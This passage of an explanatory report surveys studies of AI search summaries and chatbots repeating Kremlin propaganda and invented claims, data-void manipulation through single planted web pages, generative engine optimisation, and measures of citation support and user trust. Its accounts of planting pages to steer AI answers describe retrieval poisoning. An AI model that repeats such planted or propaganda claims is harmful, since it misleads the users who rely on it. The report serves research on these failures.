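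Those rates are nearly identical, but the answers behind them were quite different. On Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. That answer is close to ideal, but it still repeats the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude's failure rate is therefore about 70% or 20%, depending on whether a properly attributed claim counts as a failure. Mistral was asked about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

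Blocking the sites may not remove the claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13. Sadeghi similarly reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other Russian sources.

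### Openly Russian sources

Attention to the Pravda network may have distracted from more ordinary sources. In October 2025, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported ISD's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine. For each subject, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that asked for material to support a fixed view. They asked every question in five languages and collected 300 answers. About 18% of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state, such as RT, Sputnik and government ministries. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

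The rate rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. This is one of the few direct tests of loaded queries, and it supports the idea that a question's wording affects which sources an answer uses. But the questions also differed in content. The neutral question on refugees asked how European states support Ukrainians, while the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Few mainstream outlets have written such reports, so a chatbot that tried to comply had little else to cite. Gemini sometimes refused to answer such questions.

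ISD counted citations and did not measure whether the answers were false. Citing Russia's foreign ministry for the ministry's own position is appropriate. In a stranger case, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article accusing Ukrainian forces of war crimes. The citation appeared alongside verified sources in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions. The repost's web address did not show that the article came from RT, so readers had no chance of learning this without opening the page.

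The language of the question made little difference in ISD's study, but none of its five languages was Russian. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. In a comparison using the Swedish election, the Russian-language figure was 20.9%. The Pravda network supplied 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions.

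The most likely explanation for these results is that a search in Russian mostly finds pages in Russian, many of them from Russian state outlets. Like the parent who searched for "electrosmog", a Russian-speaking voter in Riga may miss reliable pages because they use different words from the search. The results fit neither side of the earlier argument very well. A coordinated campaign might have raised the rate before the election, but the rate did not rise. A shortage of pages cannot be the main cause, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

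Other studies from 2026 point to a real problem, but a smaller one than early headlines suggested. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit set up by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For the largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives, even on questions that the researchers' system had generated from the propaganda itself. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

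Greene and Shapiro's study is large enough that one or two odd questions could not drive the result. It also confirms that no single score can rank the chatbots. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions. But this average, like the site ratings, could hide a few questions on which a model fails nearly every time.

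### An invented hot-dog champion

One person with a website can fill an information void without the resources of a state-backed network. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The article described an imaginary contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Germain wrote in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that a growing number of people use this trick. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he tried it after a tip that people were doing the same across the web.

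Claude did not repeat the ranking. It may have recognised the joke, or it may never have retrieved the page, because it uses a different search service from Google's.

Google replied that data voids can lead to poor results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. It added that hardly anyone would search for this subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* found that search interest in it was a flat line. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about common questions, where other pages would have competed with Germain's. It does show that a single page can be enough to shape an AI answer, even when that page ranks its own author first.

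A second test is harder to excuse by a lack of other sources. In January 2026, search consultant Lily Ray published a made-up report that Google had just updated its ranking system, adding that the company had approved the change "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, an AI Overview was presenting the update as real, she writes in *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026). It also linked the pizza detail to Google's actual trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it did not match Google's formal announcements.

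Google announces its updates and many people follow them closely, so reliable pages about updates were easy to find. None mentioned this one, because it never happened. ChatGPT treated the lack of coverage as a reason for doubt, but the AI Overview apparently did not. The strong reputation of Ray's site in her field may have helped her story, but Germain's story succeeded on a site with little traffic.

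False claims can reach AI answers without anyone intending to deceive. In 2025 Ray received a Perplexity answer describing a "September 2025 Perspective" update to Google's rankings that did not exist. The answer cited two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray thinks the update was fabricated in an AI-written article and that other automated sites copied it until it seemed well attested. She has not traced the first article, so this is a guess, but it is consistent with experiments in which models favoured claims that several documents shared. She deleted a report she had invented herself when she learned that feeds and automated copying were spreading it.

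### Generative engine optimisation

Businesses that want to appear in AI answers use generative engine optimisation, which means changing a page so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve it, cite it or use its content. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, and much of it is harmless, such as stating a product's price clearly.

The best-known claim about generative engine optimization is that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, traces the figure to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the field. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries, altered one of the five pages, and measured that page's share of the words in the answer, giving earlier words more weight. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative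 increase of 41%. Repeating keywords, an old tactic for ordinary search, lowered it to 17.7%.

The altered page was always among the five that the model received. On the real web a page must first be found, so its average share of the answers to relevant questions is:

average share = P(retrieved) × share of the answer if retrieved

Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve, which could cancel the benefit. With hypothetical retrieval rates, if a search system retrieves the original page for 10% of the relevant questions, its average share is 0.10 × 19.3%, or 1.93%. If the rewritten page gets a 27.2% share but the system retrieves it for only 7% of the questions, the average falls slightly, to 1.90%. None of the 45 studies showed a lasting effect across several systems on whether AI search finds a page.

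The gains also come at other pages' expense, because the five pages' shares of an answer always add up to 100%. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to a page, the fifth-ranked result gained 115% and the first-ranked lost 30%. Pages that rank lowest in ordinary search may therefore have the most to gain. The experiment did not strictly require the added statistics and references to be true. A page can take up more of an answer without changing which side the model takes, so these results do not contradict the earlier finding that adding references did not make a passage more convincing to a model.

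How much such techniques help a fringe publisher depends on the competition. Germain needed none of them because his page had no rivals. Better prose would probably not get a Pravda page retrieved for a broad question about NATO. The Quiet Air Alliance is in between, since the word "electrosmog" already gets its page retrieved, alongside a few reliable ones. These conditions are close to those in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, where changing a page's text had a clear effect.

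Martinez argues that honest optimisation and manipulation work through the same channel, so we can't tell them apart by whether a publisher wants to be visible. The tests should instead be whether the text is true, whether an edit preserves its meaning, whether the publisher discloses its interests, and whether the page hides instructions to the model. By these standards, a health agency would be optimising honestly if it added the word "electrosmog" to its page on household radio waves so that the parent's search could find it.

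## Testing whether cited pages support the answer

When a summary cites a page, anyone can open it and check whether the claim is there. Researchers use two scores to measure this. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose that the parent who asked about electrosmog gets a longer summary, with ten statements and 12 links.

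| Statements in the summary | Links | Fully supported statements | Supporting links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six, each with one link to a page that fully supports it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One with two links, each to a page that supports half of it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One with four links to pages that never make the claim | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Two with no link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: ten | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. A link that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if the statement's links together support all of it and no single one does. The two scores measure different faults. A system that attached every page to every statement could have high recall, but its precision would be very low, and the parent would have to search many pages to check one sentence. If a system instead gave one statement a perfect link and the other nine no links, its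 precision would be 100% and its recall 10%.

Both scores come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, the first audit of this kind. In February and March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to questions newly posted on Reddit, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. The audit excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave links within its answers at the time.

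The answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text nearly always has support on the page it came from, but it may not address the question. The study's definitions are still in use, but its percentages are out of date because the models behind those engines are more than three years old.

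### Splitting an answer into claims

Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, which can contain several claims. More recent studies usually have a language model split the answer into claims first, as Xu and colleagues did for the AI Overviews in their study of trending queries. For example, the model splits a sentence giving the dates, city and stadiums of an American football event into one claim about the dates and city and another about the stadiums. It also replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself.

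A second prompt gives the model the list of claims and the full text of the cited pages. The model labels each claim as clearly supported, supported in vaguer terms, contradicted, absent from the pages, or in dispute because the pages disagree.

A model that checks another model's work can also be wrong, so the researchers compared its extracted claims and verdicts with human judgments. In 100 summaries, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts. People agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed, and the other two overstated the support. This is a good result, but the missed facts went unchecked and may have had more or less support than the rest.

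Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. The cited text did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7% and was inconsistent about 1.4%. The last group may not be real failures, since a summary that gives one of two conflicting dates could be reporting one of its sources accurately.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim from one of them would usually look unsupported. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the summaries that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, compared with 94.8% in health. This was mostly because Google takes current temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers in the cited forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

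The results look worse when counted by summary, as only 41.9% of summaries had support for every claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, a typical summary of 12 claims would have about a 25% chance of being fully supported (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). The actual share is higher, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some summaries. In 64 of the 7,491 summaries, no claim had support.

### Much lower scores elsewhere

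Agnoli and colleagues got a far worse result for health questions. They treated each paragraph or bullet point in an AI Overview as one statement and compared it with the pages linked to it. For instance, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, but none of the linked pages did.

Their checker, a model called HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could judge. When two people reviewed a sample of 100, HallOumi turned out to be too strict. It accepted only 51 of the 67 statements that the reviewers accepted (a sensitivity of 76.1%), and rejected 30 of the 33 that they rejected (a specificity of 90.9%). A standard formula from medical screening corrects for such errors:

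corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The linked pages therefore supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements. The plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements.

A further 20.8% of all statements in the summaries were factual but had no citation. If we add these to the cited statements that HallOumi could judge, about 40% of the total were supported. This is the nearest equivalent to citation recall, which was 51.5% in 2023. The questions, systems and counting rules all differ, so we can't conclude from these figures that AI search has got worse.

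The New York Times commissioned the best-known test of AI Overviews from Oumi, the startup that built HallOumi. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints the Times report. Oumi used 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, a test set that OpenAI designed to be difficult. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's summaries used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

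| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct summaries with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The summaries became more accurate, but their citations supported them less well. With Gemini 3, the cited text supported 67% of individual claims, and only 39% of summaries were both correct and fully supported.

Some of the failures were plain misreadings. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction. Others were harder to classify. One AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. One of the three cited sources gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, Wikipedia, gave both years. A checker could reasonably call that claim either supported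 or disputed.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key can affect the accuracy figures, but not whether a page contains a claim. The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger, particularly against the report's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate seems to be based on the assumption that every Google search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA. Oumi also sells tools for building models like its checker, and the human check it describes of HallOumi's verdicts covered only 25 summaries.

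In the 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, journalists judged that 31% of chatbots' answers about the news had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The rate was 72% for Gemini and under 25% for each of the other chatbots. The journalists knew their own broadcasters' reporting well, so they could spot misattributed claims that an automatic check might pass. But the 31% also includes answers with no sources at all, so it is hard to compare with a rate for individual claims.

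Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored links instead of statements, so their result is closer to citation precision. They gave ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where people answer one another's questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages, using a five-point scale that allows for partial distortions, such as dropping an important qualifier. For 30.6% of citations, the answer distorted the source or made a claim the source did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

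The paper also reports that 96% of one Grok model's answers contained a flawed link, though the flaw might be only an unsuitable type of source. It wrongly presents this as up to 96% of users encountering at least one misleading citation. Any link in a nine-link answer could be flawed, so even a fairly careful system will produce many answers with one bad link.

### Why the figures differ

The studies differ most in the text they allow as evidence.

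| Study | Questions | Evidence for each claim | If a page was unreadable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page the summary cites | Claim usually counts as unsupported | 89.0% of claims supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Only the pages linked to that statement | Statement left out, unless another linked page supports it | 56.7% of cited statements supported |
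| Oumi | Short, difficult factual questions | The exact passages that the summary's links point to | Whole summary left out | 67% of claims supported |
| Seo and colleagues | Expert and practical questions | The one cited page | Citation left out | 69.4% of citations free of serious distortion |

Suppose a summary advises a regular bedtime without a link, but links another sentence to the health agency's page, which gives the same advice. Xu and colleagues would count the advice as supported because the page is among the summary's sources. Agnoli and colleagues would count it as an uncited statement. Their rule is more useful to the parent because it tests whether a reader who clicks the nearest link will find the claim, whereas Xu and colleagues' rule tests whether the summary as a whole reflects its sources.

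Question length explains little of the gap between the two studies, even though the health study's questions were much longer than most trending searches. When Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of up to 44 words, HallOumi's support rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. The rate was 46.3% for the most complex questions and 52.2% for the simplest. Subject doesn't explain the gap either, since health was the best category in the study of trending searches, although that result comes from only 74 summaries.

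The choice of checker explains more of the gap. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness added almost ten points, while the other study's checker made few errors, and those were too lenient. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the studies' different rules about which pages count as evidence, but confirming that would require applying both rules to the same summaries.

At least one claim lacked support in 58% of the AI Overviews for trending searches, and in 56% of the correct ones in Oumi's test. The similarity may be a coincidence, given how different the questions were. Counting by claim in one case and by summary in the other helps explain why some headlines reported that about one claim in nine was unsupported, while others reported that more than half of correct answers were "ungrounded". A summary of a dozen claims counts as ungrounded if just one of them lacks support.

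Pages that can't be retrieved can bias the results in either direction. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the web addresses in their data, and most of the rest were on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. They call their failure rates conservative because they expect those sites to be the most problematic. It seems likely that those sites are lower-quality sources, but a forum post may support a sentence as well as any other page.

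*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 web addresses from ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% had no saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A missing copy suggests that the page never existed, though a few may have, since the archive misses some real pages. The worst system was Google's Gemini 2.5 research agent, which averaged 113 addresses per question.

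This fault is easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links before answering, the share of dead links fell below 1%. AI Overviews may invent fewer addresses, since Google already has the addresses of the pages it retrieves. Readers notice a dead link as soon as they click it, but it takes them several minutes to find that a working page doesn't contain the claim.

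### Whether the page influenced the answer

A page can support a sentence without having influenced it. A model may answer from what it learned in training, and the system may then look for a page that supports the answer. That citation would pass all the checks above.

Agnoli and colleagues found signs that the cited pages may not be supplying the medical content of the summaries. They compared how well the cited pages supported each summary with the summary's score on physicians' marking criteria for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, effectively zero. Summaries with no citations scored 40.4% on those criteria and summaries with citations scored 39.2%, a difference well within chance. If the content came from the cited pages, we would expect summaries that followed them closely to score better, or at least differently.

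They offer three explanations. The pages may be out of date or lack the advice physicians wanted, in which case following them would not help. Gemini may rely mainly on its training. Or the system may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, and more than one may be true. There was also a weak positive correlation of 0.06 among short single questions.

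Oumi's results fit the second explanation fairly well. A newer model with more built-in knowledge could answer more questions correctly while relying less on the retrieved text, so its citations would match its sentences less often. But the mismatch could also arise because Oumi checked each claim against the passages that Google's links point to, while the model may have used other parts of those pages or pages it did not cite.

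Nobody outside Google can examine Gemini's internal activity to settle this, but researchers can study open models. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They told the model to add a citation only if it used the document. They then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other to find out which parts changed its decision to cite.

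The model's decision to cite depended heavily on a shallow match. If "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model marked the name early, and that mark later made a citation more likely. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors, though we would expect it to be if the model cited the document because the answer came from there. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted, with almost no effect on the answers.

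Van Dort and Heuss tested carefully, but they tested only one small model reading very short documents. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they have not shown that it ignored the documents. We also cannot infer much from their result about AI Overviews, which use a much larger model and may add their links in a separate step.

For obscure claims, we can sometimes prove that a page influenced an answer without looking inside the model. Lily Ray writes in *The AI Slop Loop* that her site was the only one reporting a Google update she had invented, so the AI Overview's detail about leftover pizza could hardly have come from training or from an honest source. Pages therefore seem to have the most influence where the model knows least, which is also where data voids occur.

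The parent's question is less clear-cut. Claims that radio waves lower melatonin have been on the web for years, so a model could have learned the claim in training and attached the Quiet Air Alliance's page afterwards. If so, removing the Alliance from the search results would remove the link but might leave the claim in the answer. This may partly explain why blocking a list of Kremlin-aligned sites in the Global Disinformation Index's test hardly changed how many answers agreed with those sites' claims, though other sites could have supplied the same stories.

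### A perfect score for a false answer

The system could instead have taken all ten statements in its summary from the Alliance's article, including claims that electrosmog lowers melatonin, that children absorb more of it than adults, and that symptoms appear within days. If each statement had one link to the article, and the article made exactly that claim, recall and precision would both be 100%. The summary based on the campaigners' article would then score much higher than the earlier one, which had a recall of 70% and a precision of 67% but may have correctly told the parent that studies have found no effect on sleep.

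The scores measure what they were designed to measure. Liu and colleagues told their judges to accept a statement if an ordinary reader would agree to it with "According to the cited pages" in front. "According to the Quiet Air Alliance, electrosmog lowers melatonin" is true, because the Alliance does claim it. The judges add the attribution that the summary left out, then score the summary as if readers could see it.

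Naming the source in a summary therefore does not raise these scores. "Electrosmog lowers melatonin" and "The Quiet Air Alliance, a campaign group, claims that electrosmog lowers melatonin" both count as supported, although readers can tell only from the second that the claim comes from a campaign group. On a graded scale like that of Seo and colleagues, a summary might lose a point for dropping the Alliance's "We believe". The score would not reflect the group's lack of scientists unless the checker also judged the source.

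Similarly, in real summaries, Thomas Germain's page fully supported Google's claim that he was a hot-dog champion, and Ray's page fully supported the claim about an update that never took place.

These cases matter more because the evidence suggests that systems are generally no worse at reporting bad sources than good ones, so a fidelity check is unlikely to catch many fringe claims by accident. Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent, but they give no figure for the strength of the relationship. Seo and colleagues tested for distortion and also rated whether each source was a suitable type for its subject, so a personal blog might pass for a cooking question but fail for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations went to unsuitable sources.

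They also rated whether a page's purpose fit the question, and 5.1% of citations failed. If the three kinds of failure were unrelated, we would expect 0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051, or 0.42% of citations, to fail in all three ways. The observed share was also 0.42%, but the failures could still be related, because links between pairs of failures can cancel out. Their other figures imply that about 6.6% of citations were both distorted and from an unsuitable source, compared with the 8.3% we would expect by chance. This means the models distorted about 24% of the unsuitable sources and 33% of the suitable ones.

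In these data, systems report dubious sources at least as faithfully as good ones. The mix of models may explain the difference. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but distorted 42.3% of what it cited, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time but distorted 12.3%, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which measure they used. The suitability ratings depend on the type of publication, so a fringe group that published its claims as research papers might well be rated suitable.

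Because the health study found no link between support and accuracy, finding support for every sentence tells us almost nothing about whether a physician would approve of the answer. Seo and colleagues report that all ten models reached the same conclusion on a medical question about vitamin A in fish oil, but their citations differed in quality. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the fidelity check.

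Faithful citation has some value even when the source is bad. If the link beside the claim about melatonin leads to the Alliance's article, a parent who clicks it will see the capital letters, the 14 sleep diaries and the discount on shielding paint. If the link instead leads to a health agency's page that never mentions melatonin, the parent may assume that the agency agrees.

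## How readers judge a summary with citations

An accurate link to the Quiet Air Alliance helps only the parents who open it or at least check the source's name. Biswas and Lin review research on web credibility that suggests how those parents might judge the source. Soo Young Rieh distinguished the guess people make about a page before opening it from the judgment they make while reading it. People often make both quickly, from cues such as a familiar name or a tidy layout.

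Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew describe a slower but better method, "lateral reading", which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. A parent doing this would soon leave the Alliance's article, search for the group's name in a new tab and perhaps find a news story about its links to a paint seller.

A summary makes the quick judgments harder because it keeps few of the page's cues. Lateral reading is still possible and may even be easier, since the parent can ask a chatbot who runs the Alliance and get an answer in seconds. But the parent needs a name to search for and a reason to be suspicious, and a calm sentence about melatonin provides neither. Typing "are you sure?" is not lateral reading, because the question goes back to the system that made the claim.

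### How many people look at the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
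| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

At that rate, if 10,000 parents saw the electrosmog summary, about 100 would click one of its links, and not all of them would choose the Alliance's.

Pew did not see the pages that people saw but ran each search again in April, so it may have misclassified some visits. It also collected only the first three links in each summary and could have missed clicks on the rest. Questions are more likely to produce a summary, and people who ask a simple question might not have clicked anything even without one. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite in their study of trending queries, provides better evidence on this point. It found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing satisfaction. Pew's figures imply a fall of 47%, so the summaries probably account for most of the difference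 Pew found.

People can also learn a source's name by hovering over the link, without clicking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the highest hover and click rates, both for ChatGPT, were only about 22% and 12%. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, but people outside a study probably check less.

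In surveys, people report far more checking. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and 94.7% said that they verified answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did. These results are compatible with Pew's, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". One of the most common methods was looking up more information online, which is close to lateral reading and would not be captured by a count of clicks on cited links. However, Aslett and colleagues found that searching to check a false article can make people more likely to believe it.

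### Links as a reason for trust

A link can reassure people who never open it. One interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research".

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 adults representative of the US population. Participants read answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The information was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied how they presented it. Some people saw it as ordinary search results and others as a plain AI answer. The rest saw the AI answer with one addition:

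- reference links, some of them valid and others broken or invented
- coloured highlighting to show the AI's confidence in each passage
- the share of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful
- an explanation of how AI search works

Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was.

Links increased trust in AI answers, and invalid links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, who generally trusted AI answers less than graduates did.

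The effect varied widely around this average, depending on the subject. Links significantly increased trust on only three of the nine queries, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI. They had no significant effect on trust for vaccines or climate change, the subjects closest to the parent's question, though each query had less data than the full set, so the study could have missed a small effect. Participants trusted the AI answer slightly less than the same information in ordinary results, which is some evidence against the fear that people believe whatever an AI tells them. But this was the only result whose statistical significance changed in a robustness check.

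Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, and others got random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations increased trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

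The two experiments may have had different results because they used different kinds of bad links. A broken link can look fine until someone clicks it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, hovering over a citation showed its web address, so a person who had asked about the Moon might see the address of a page about mortgages. But participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. In the other 90%, random and valid citations looked the same, as numbers in square brackets. The lower trust must therefore have come from the few answers people checked, from people who caught one bad citation and then doubted later answers, or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

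People who hovered over a random citation rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference well within chance. Seeing that a citation was nonsense seems to have cancelled its benefit without making people distrust the answer. Answers that people checked received lower ratings in general, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, since people are more likely to check answers they already doubt.

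### What people ask next

Biswas and Lin looked for doubt in users' replies to a chatbot's answers in real conversations. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. This is much higher than the rate of clicks on Google's summaries, but it leaves out everyone who read an answer and left. It also counts people who checked privately and then continued the conversation as having accepted the answer.

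The doubt was concentrated in a minority of conversations, so the average of 28.7% describes few conversations well. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

When an answer contained words of uncertainty, the odds that the user asked for evidence instead of accepting it were about 10% higher. If hedges prompt some of this checking, users may check summaries that leave them out slightly less. Users were also slightly more likely to question answers that invoked research or experts, perhaps because such phrases are more common on disputed subjects. None of these associations establishes a cause.

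### From trusting a summary to believing its claim

People can trust an answer without changing their minds. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured opinions directly (this Xu is not the one who studied trending queries). They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a subject had the same 12 results, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, based only on those results, that mentioned just the benefits or just the harms.

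The summaries changed people's views even though they added no information. Compared with a page that had no summary, a summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Two groups that saw the same 12 results therefore ended up 0.77 points apart. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and their support for policies, by about a third of a point each. The effects of summaries of benefits on those two measures could have been due to chance. However, a direct comparison of the two kinds of summary found no significant difference in the size of their effects on any of the three measures, so these results do not show that summaries of harms persuade better.

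The effects are modest, and Xu, Dash and colleagues measured them right after people saw the page. Participants could not click anything and had not chosen the topic, whereas a worried parent might read more carefully or already have a firm opinion.

The experiment also does not show how much a source's reputation matters. Xu, Dash and colleagues gave the results bland, made-up addresses such as "factcenter.com" to keep reputation from affecting the answers. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, varied whether a link was valid or relevant, but a broken link might carry a health agency's name and a working one might lead to the Alliance. None of these three experiments attached the same claim to a reputable source for some people and a fringe source for others. People who trust a summary may plausibly believe a fringe claim because the summary hides its origin, but these experiments do not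 test that.

A direct test would show every participant the sentence "Electrosmog can disturb children's sleep by lowering melatonin". Researchers would randomly assign each participant a version that links to the Alliance, to a health agency or to nothing, and would name the source in the text for half the participants. They would then ask whether the claim is true.

The low rates of checking suggest what they might find. Suppose that 60% of parents believe the claim if they don't notice its source, and 20% believe it if they see that it comes from a campaign group. Let s be the share who notice:

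share who believe = 0.60 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

Suppose 60% of parents believe the claim when they don't see that it comes from a campaign group, and 20% believe it when they do. If 10% hover over the link and see the group's name, 56% of all parents believe the claim. If only 1% hover, 59.6% do. If the summary identifies the group in the sentence and 80% of readers take it in, the figure falls to 28%. (The 60%, 20% and 80% are invented.) Even a very revealing name does little good if it appears only when readers hover over a link and few of them do. Hovering may help less than these figures suggest, because the parents who hover may be the ones who already doubted the claim. A parent who has never heard of the Quiet Air Alliance might also find its name reassuring, so a summary would need to describe the group as well as name it.

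### Labels, highlighting and marks of dispute

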